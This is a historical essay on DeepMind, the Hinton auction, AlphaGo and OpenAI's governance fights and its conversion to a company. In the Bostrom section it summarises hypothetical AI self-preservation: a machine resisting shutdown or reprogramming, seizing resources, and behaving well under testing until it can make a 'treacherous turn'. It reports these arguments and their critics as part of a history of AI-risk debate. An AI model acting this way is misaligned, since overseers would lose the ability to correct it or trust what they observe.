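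They held the auction in December, during the field's main conference on neural networks, at a casino hotel beside Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, a young London company that wanted to build general intelligence. They emailed their bids to Hinton in his hotel room. Each bid had to beat the last by at least $1 million, and the auction would end if an hour went by without a new one. DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares, dropped out early. (Hinton was on its advisory board at the time, according to his curriculum vitae.) Microsoft left at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton suspended the auction for the night. The next day he ended it and chose Google, although the price might have gone higher, because he cared more about where the three would work.

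At CIFAR's rate of $500,000 a year, $44 million would have paid for its program for 88 years. Google was buying three people and their methods when very few researchers knew how to train such a network, and it could apply the methods at once to existing products such as speech and image search. The price was high for a company without revenue, but small for Google. Graduate students and rival companies also learned from it what the skill was worth. The losing bidders still wanted people who could do the same work, and Hinton's former students and collaborators were the obvious candidates.

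When Google announced its purchase of Hinton's start-up in March 2013, the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) quoted the university's president on the value of letting researchers follow their curiosity. It mentioned a $600,000 gift from Google to Hinton's group but did not give the sale price. Hinton would divide his time between the university and the company. The purchase included the rights to AlexNet's code, which the Computer History Museum could publish only after five years of talks with Google.

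### Little talk of danger

Neither the university's release nor the AlexNet paper mentions any risk from the technology. In the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton predict that faster GPUs and bigger datasets will be enough to improve their results. They expected criticism from people who thought neural networks did not work, so they wrote about error rates.

A program that mislabeled one picture in six gave people little reason to fear that machines would take control. Surveillance was a more immediate concern, because a method for recognizing objects in photographs could obviously be developed to recognize people. The Serbelloni group had listed techniques of detection among the dangers in 1972. Hinton cared how research was used, and had left the United States partly because of a weapons program. But he had objected then to what governments might do with computers, and Google's purchase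 did not obviously raise that objection.

Hinton changed his mind about the larger danger much later, and left Google in 2023 to speak about it freely. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright links the change to the success of Hinton's approach, which worked so well that he worried about what it would release. In an interview that Sandusky quotes, Hinton asked people to compare how many researchers were making AI systems better with how many were "preventing them from getting out of control".

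## DeepMind and the bet on general intelligence, 2010–2016

DeepMind, the London company that left the auction for Hinton's group early, set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term most researchers avoided. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis that the idea of machines more intelligent than people was "almost taboo" in the field, whose early promises had ended in failure and lost funding.

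Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, had been the world's second-best chess player under 14, then a designer of video games, then a neuroscientist at University College London. He met Legg there, at the unit Hinton had founded. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother and had left Oxford to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims.

Legg brought a definition of what they wanted to build. He and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

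Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the program under test, μ is an environment such as a game, and V is the reward the program can expect to collect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that could simulate the environment. Simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can use the formula to grade a real machine. But it does suggest the experiment of putting one learning program into many games and giving it nothing but the score.

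### The first investors

The founders looked for money among people who took AGI seriously, many of whom feared it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the summit in San Francisco in August 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues report in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to start with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million.

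The fund of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, invested in DeepMind only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Tallinn has corrected accounts that say he funded it from the start alongside Thiel. Elon Musk invested after a lunch at his rocket company, SpaceX, where he said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there.

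Legg already had ties to Yudkowsky's circle. His thesis had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch, according to estropico (2009). In the thesis's last chapter, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power". (The *Superintelligence FAQ* says he used the phrase in interviews.) In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

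DeepMind's founders gave several reasons for building a technology they considered dangerous. Legg thought people could not make a machine safe until they had some idea how it would work, so abstract analysis alone would be shaky. Suleyman has said he sees no contradiction, because the goal was to reduce the harms of a technology that would also bring huge benefits. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. But any rival who also understands the risks can use the same reasoning. Legg saw part of this problem in 2011, when he warned of an arms race if companies or governments "start to secretly panic".

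### Yudkowsky's argument

When Yudkowsky helped found his institute in 2000, he wanted to build a superhuman machine as quickly as possible. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would be deadly unless its makers solved a problem nobody was working on. His fullest early statement of this view is a 2008 paper, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk".

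Yudkowsky defined intelligence as the ability to predict the outcomes of possible actions and choose the action whose outcome ranks highest by some standard. Better prediction makes a machine more effective by its own standard but gives it no reason to adopt another. He argued that people picture a very intelligent machine as a very intelligent person because every intelligent thing they have met was human. Humans care about kindness and fairness because of how their ancestors evolved, but a machine will care about these things only if somebody manages to build that concern into it. It could be dangerous without hating anyone, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

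Yudkowsky gave the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to the common mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it can. In his example, someone argues that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities. The argument leaves out any motive for building them. People make the same mistake when they reason that a machine able to cure every disease will do so, and a pessimist could make it by arguing only that the machine could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's case therefore also needs the premise that a machine can pursue almost any large goal better with more matter and energy, including the matter people are using.

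He also thought that programmers could easily give an AI the wrong goal without noticing. He told a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that learned to find camouflaged tanks in photographs and passed a test on pictures its makers had held back from training. But the tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Held-back examples cannot expose this kind of mistake if they share the training set's flaw.

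Yudkowsky did not foresee that the leading systems would learn mainly from human writing, which is full of human values. Training on this writing makes it easier for a machine to represent what people want, though not necessarily to act on it.

### Learning Atari games from the screen

DeepMind's first well-known system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score rather than from correct answers. This is difficult when points come well after the actions that earned them. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores only when the ball breaks a brick.

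The system dealt with this through Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins published in 1989. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each move it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

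Suppose the program values a move to the left at 2.0. It moves left, a brick breaks for 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 3.0. With γ at 0.9, the move now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the old estimate was 1.7 too low. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.17 = 2.17. The program will use this higher figure the next time it corrects its estimate for the move before this one, so over many updates the moves that set up the shot also get credit for the brick.

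For a small problem, the program can store every estimate in a table. Legg had tested refinements of such methods in his thesis, on artificial worlds of 21 to 70 positions. DeepMind's Atari program used four successive screens as input, to capture which way things were moving, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^67,970 possible inputs, too many for a table. The program instead used a convolutional network, which took the screens as input and gave a value for every joystick action. Back-propagation adjusted the network's weights, using figures such as the 3.7 above as the correct answers.

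Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with Q-learning had often been unstable, partly because successive screens are nearly identical and a network trained on them in order loses what it learned earlier. DeepMind's program stored up to a million recent screens and trained on random samples from them. It also made random moves, constantly at first and later one time in ten, to keep discovering new possibilities.

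Volodymyr Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind reported average scores on seven games in December 2013:

| Game | Program | Expert human |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The program beat earlier learning systems on six of the seven games. Compared with human players, it did worst in games where a good strategy takes a long time to raise the score. A larger version, published in Nature in 2015, reached at least 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points, because random moves almost never got that far.

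DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game, which was impressive because most earlier game programs contained knowledge of one particular game. In 2011 Legg had said that human-level AI would be close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from the screen and "transfer understanding across games". DeepMind had made a start on the learning, but it had to train a new network for each game, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

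### The sale to Google

Larry Page, Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration of the Atari program and wanted to buy DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), adds to older accounts of the sale. According to CFR, the think tank that hosted its launch, the book draws on extensive interviews with Hassabis, so it may favor his view of events. Mallaby reports, according to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre reason for 2012, and it does seem odd, since so few people then would even use the term AGI.

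Hassabis had told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but he disliked fund-raising and needed computing power that Google could supply. He and his co-founders would sell only if nobody could use their technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues say that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. In Mallaby's account, which may also be true, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company and resented losing it.

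Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 but did not announce the price. The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives $400 million, Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* about $600 million, and Metz and colleagues $650 million. British newspapers reported £400 million, which was about $660 million at the time, so the $400 million figure may be the amount in pounds mislabeled as dollars. Pulse found in the British company register that Thiel's fund held 27 percent of the shares and Hassabis held 21 percent.

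The ethics board first met on August 14, 2015, at SpaceX. Musk and another investor, Reid Hoffman, attended, and by the end of the year both were backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Hassabis considered this a betrayal. The board never became the overseer the founders had wanted, and Google did not publish the names of its members. DeepMind's leaders spent several more years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported. The ban on military use also weakened. In February 2025 Google removed from its public principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-signed the announcement.

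The LessWrong reviewer thinks DeepMind might have been able to stay independent, since OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that raising enough money was possible, though hard. But they raised most of it after investors had seen what language models could do, while DeepMind in 2013 had a program that played Breakout well.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and its critics

Six months after the sale, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made Yudkowsky's argument more carefully and brought it to a much larger audience. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also argued that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. A machine is less likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it, so it has reason to protect itself and keep its goal unchanged.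 It also has reason to gather resources, because they help with most goals.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarizes one of Bostrom's examples, in which a machine's only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. To get more computing power, it converts the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computers. Bostrom also thought testing might not reveal the danger, because a machine that was still weak would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. He called this possibility the treacherous turn. If the machine's intelligence then grew very quickly, people would have no time to correct the mistake.

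Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Many AI researchers were impatient with such warnings. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, told reporters at an Nvidia conference in March 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might matter in hundreds of years, but that nobody could do anything useful about it yet and that job losses were more pressing. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, later replied that a closer comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison was the better one, since Google had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, which was trying to build general intelligence. Ng's estimate of hundreds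 of years also now looks too long.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed Bostrom's argument that greater intelligence would bring greater power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small difference in brains gave people their dominance over apes. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such gain, and suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. He also proposed telling the machine to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, since it could read their biographies. Present language models could make a fair attempt at predicting that disapproval, so he was right that learning what those people valued would not be the hard part. Bostrom, however, was worried about a machine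 that knows what people want and pursues something else.

Ben Goertzel, who had put "artificial general intelligence" on the cover of a book at Legg's suggestion, objected to Bostrom's proposal to regulate AI strictly, perhaps by allowing only a few approved researchers to work on it. In *Superintelligence*, an essay named after Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) complained that arguments showing disaster to be possible were often discussed as if they showed it to be likely. This is a fair criticism. He added that the dangers of machines that maximize a reward were not dangers of AI in general. This point was less reassuring because DeepMind's systems did maximize a reward.

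### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves, so looking only four moves ahead means considering nearly 4 billion sequences. Lighthill thought this combinatorial explosion would defeat general-purpose AI. DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, used two neural networks to reduce the number of sequences it had to consider.

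The policy network gave each legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and predicted the player's next move 57 percent of the time. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search didn't have to continue to the end of the game. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, from games AlphaGo played against itself.

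The search made many passes forward from the current position. At each step it followed the move with the highest total of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of earlier passes through that move, P is its probability from the policy network, n is the number of passes through it, and N is the number through all the moves together. (The real formula also has a constant.) Suppose there have been 100 passes. One move has a P of 0.5, 80 passes and an average of 0.55, for a total of 0.55 + 5/81, or about 0.61. Another has a P of 0.2, 19 passes and an average of 0.52, and its total is 0.52 + 2/20 = 0.62. The search tries the second move next, although it has done slightly worse so far, because it has had less attention. At the end of a pass, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game and updated the averages. After thousands of passes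 it played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Lee had won 18 international titles and expected to win easily, but AlphaGo won 4–1. According to Metz and colleagues, 200 million people watched, and most researchers had thought such a program was ten years away.

In the second game AlphaGo made a move that, according to its policy network, a human player had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo's search had found that it was strong. Lee won the fourth game with a move that the network had rated just as unlikely. AlphaGo's search had hardly explored that move, and the program played badly afterwards. DeepMind wanted to build general intelligence, but AlphaGo was in one way less general than the Atari program, because its designers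 had built in the rules of Go.

### Did AlphaGo cause China's 2017 plan?

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI gave the best evidence for this view when they told The New York Times in July 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians.

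But the Chinese government had begun promoting AI before AlphaGo beat any professional. Baidu's chief executive proposed a national "China Brain" project in March 2015, and that July the State Council made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy. The five-year plan that legislators approved on March 16, 2016, the day after the Seoul match ended, also mentioned AI, but they had received the draft before the first game. Chinese planners also had an American example to follow, since the Obama White House published reports on AI policy in October 2016.

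AlphaGo's Seoul match is a more plausible influence on China's national AI plan than its 3–0 win over Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, which features prominently in Kai-Fu Lee's account. The Seoul match most likely made AI more urgent to officials who already intended to support it. The Ke Jie match took place in May 2017, eight weeks before the plan was published, which was probably too late to shape much of it, and Chinese authorities blocked live broadcasts of the match.

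## OpenAI's change from charity to company, 2015–2026

In January 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's three founders helped organize a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a new organization concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the conference, which was closed to reporters. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it. The program in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had come out the previous summer, spoke in that session, and Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the panel. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, also attended the conference.

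The conference produced an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which recommends more research on making AI safe and useful. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," it says, much as Norbert Wiener had concluded in 1960. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis and Jensen Huang all signed. The Future of Life Institute later wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that nearly everyone there had signed by the end. The institute organized the conference, so its account may be favorable, but the signers were the leading people in the field, and the group at Villa Serbelloni in 1972 had proposed no action. The letter was also easy to sign, because it doesn't mention extinction or a machine takeover and didn't require anyone to stop or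 slow their work.

Musk ended the conference by announcing a gift of $10 million for safety research. The institute planned to award $6 million of it to the best proposals, according to Open Philanthropy, which added money of its own. By July, 37 research groups had shared about $7 million (Fortune, 2015), an average of less than $200,000 each.

### The emails of 2015

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made their correspondence public, and the online archive Tech Emails has collected many of the exhibits.

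Altman gave no reasons for thinking that AI could not be stopped. He and Musk had also been planning a public letter about regulating AI, and in June he proposed delaying the letter until their laboratory was under way. In the same email he suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk answered, "Agree on all." Both men feared that a few people at Google would control a very powerful technology, but their own first plan also gave control to a small group.

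Musk's fear of DeepMind seems to have been real. He had invested in the company and tried to buy it, and in February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. But starting a rival also speeds up the race that makes a powerful laboratory dangerous. On the day OpenAI opened, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's researchers, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

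The founders publicly presented openness as their answer to the danger. In its announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world and would spread AI "as broadly and evenly" as possible. Sutskever became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Three weeks later, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers told Musk that publishing AI research might make the world less safe. Summarizing the argument for his colleagues, Sutskever said that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and the first advanced system will improve very fast, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware.

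Sutskever's solution was to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its first reply to Musk's lawsuit. The exchange weakens his later complaint that the company stopped sharing its work. It also means the founders privately held a more qualified view of openness than the one they had just announced.

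### What the donors gave

Altman and Brockman had planned to announce $100 million. Musk told them to use a much larger number, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The announcement therefore said that Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and others had "committed" $1 billion, and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

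Musk gave $38 million, according to evidence at the trial. OpenAI says other donors gave more than $90 million, which brings the total to about $130 million, or 13 percent of the announced sum. In February 2016 Altman had asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, and Musk gave much less than that $60 million. He stopped giving because he thought his partners were about to turn the charity into a company without him.

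### The cost estimates of 2017

Early in 2016, Sutskever still thought that AI lacked key ideas and that large clusters of computers mattered less than talented people. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He told Musk that, until recently, a company with thousands of chips could run many experiments at once but could not run one large experiment much faster than anyone else, so a university could keep up. AlexNet had needed only two gaming GPUs and six days of training. But engineers had now learned to make hundreds of GPUs work on a single network, and the smallest cluster that would keep a laboratory competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

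In July he put figures on this in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000. He thought AGI would require less than $10 billion in hardware, and that OpenAI's spending would have to grow exponentially to reach it.

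Donations could cover the first year. But if the bill, excluding salaries, started at $18 million and tripled annually (an illustrative rate, since Sutskever gave none), the first three years would cost $18 million, $54 million and $162 million. That total of $234 million is more than OpenAI ever raised as a charity. The sixth year alone would cost about $4.4 billion. Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions.

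The estimates were rough. Sutskever also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and his $10 billion was far too low, since OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025 (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Still, he was right that a charity could not keep up with Google. OpenAI could have stayed small and worked on safety instead of trying to keep up, but the founders did not want a small role because they believed that the laboratory that built AGI would decide how the world used it.

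### Who would control the company

By the summer of 2017, all the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. On July 21 Musk forwarded a newspaper report on China's new national AI plan and wrote that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and suggested starting a company in 2018, followed eventually by a government project. On August 11 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event", and the founders spent the next six weeks negotiating.

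Musk wanted to hold 50 to 60 percent of the shares, be chief executive and appoint four directors, while the other founders would appoint three. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence once the board had grown to sixteen. OpenAI's timeline of the dispute describes his proposal as a demand for "absolute control" and omits his statement that the arrangement would change. In September Musk's wealth manager registered a company for this arrangement, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

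Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms, but on September 20 they wrote to him that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They had founded OpenAI partly because they feared that Hassabis could become a dictator, and they argued that it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become one. In the same email, they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had affected their own decisions.

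Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was funding their start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

The founders then considered selling a digital currency, but OpenAI's safety researchers worried about side effects, and Musk thought it would ruin the organization's credibility. He preferred to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which he believed was the only business that could pay to compete with Google. The staff didn't want to work there, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he put the chance that OpenAI would matter beside Google at "0%. Not 1%", and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI did come to matter beside Google, though it needed billions of dollars to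 do so.

### The charter and the capped-profit company

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met the conditions. OpenAI also foreshadowed its next changes by writing that it expected to need substantial resources and, for safety reasons, to publish less.

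In March 2019 the charity created a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes with capped returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion.

| Total profits paid out | 1 percent of them | Investor keeps | Non-profit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
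| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The cap would affect this investor only after OpenAI had paid out $100 billion, so the promise would matter little unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI's founders expected it to. In their announcement they predicted that, if they succeeded, they would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they owed to investors and staff, and nearly all of it would belong to the charity.

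The non-profit's board also kept control of the company. Only a minority of its members could have a financial stake in it, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the charter first, even if they lost money as a result.

### Microsoft's $13 billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 because it feared Google's lead in AI. Musk had supported OpenAI for the same reason. In an email that June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he was "very, very worried" after examining Google's abilities in machine learning and thought Microsoft was several years behind. The email became public years later in the American government's antitrust case against Google.

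By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, including a $10 billion deal that year, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That was a hundred times what all the donors had given. Much of it was computing time in Microsoft's own data centers, where OpenAI trained its GPT models. In return Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its products, except for AGI. The non-profit's six board members, who had no duty to Microsoft, would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so on paper they could one day deny Microsoft the most valuable technology it had paid for.

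Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from supplying its computers as well as from their written agreements, because OpenAI could not have moved its work elsewhere quickly. In 2016, OpenAI could still have done without a deal with Microsoft. When Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million that year, on condition that it promote Microsoft's products, Musk said that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the condition.

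### The dismissal of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four were Sutskever, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

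Toner said in a podcast interview the following May that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had misinformed them several times about the company's safety procedures. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to remove her from the board after she published a paper that criticized OpenAI. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

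Altman's supporters thought the board had acted rashly and could not explain its decision. In March 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI's next board concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman. It also found that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not caused his dismissal, and that his conduct had not required it. Altman conceded that he should have handled his disagreement with Toner more gracefully. In 2025 he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". Both accounts may be largely true, since the directors could have had good reason to distrust him and still have prepared badly for his dismissal.

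Nobody disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. But within three days Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. If the board had held out, it might have lost most of the company's staff. Sutskever also signed the letter, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

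Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first. The non-profit's power to dismiss its chief executive had depended in practice on the consent of the staff and Microsoft. This suggests that the 2019 structure was weaker than its rules implied, because employees' shares and Microsoft's computers gave both groups a strong interest in undoing any decision that put the mission ahead of growth. The episode doesn't prove that no charity could govern such a company, since a board that published its evidence on the first day might have kept more of both groups' consent.

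### The conversion of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' profits. The non-profit would have received shares and given up control. Investors pressed OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, the Japanese firm leading its $40 billion funding round, could reduce its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not do so by the end of 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported. Musk opposed the plan, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid that OpenAI's board rejected. The bid made it harder for OpenAI to argue that the charity's control was worth little.

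OpenAI gave up part of the plan in May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The version it completed on October 28, 2025 left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation received 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors got the rest, and their returns were no longer capped.

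Whether the charity gained depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the caps, it would have received little from moderate profits and nearly everything from enormous ones. It now gets about a quarter in either case, with a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion by May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). At that value, the imaginary investor who paid $10 million for 1 percent would have a stake worth $8.5 billion, if later share sales had not diluted it. The old limit was $1 billion. The charity's own shares are worth more than $200 billion. Almost the same people sit on the boards of the charity and the company, so it is hard to imagine the charity overruling the company.

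### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case and sued again in federal court that August. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts a duty to use it only for that purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, expected the whole case to depend on whether the founders had made such an agreement. In March 2025 she called the question "a toss-up" and refused to block the conversion, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

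She sent the case to trial in January 2026, saying there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the non-profit structure, as Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters. Some of that evidence came from Brockman's private journal. He had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes another damaging line: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". ("B-corp" here means a public benefit corporation.)

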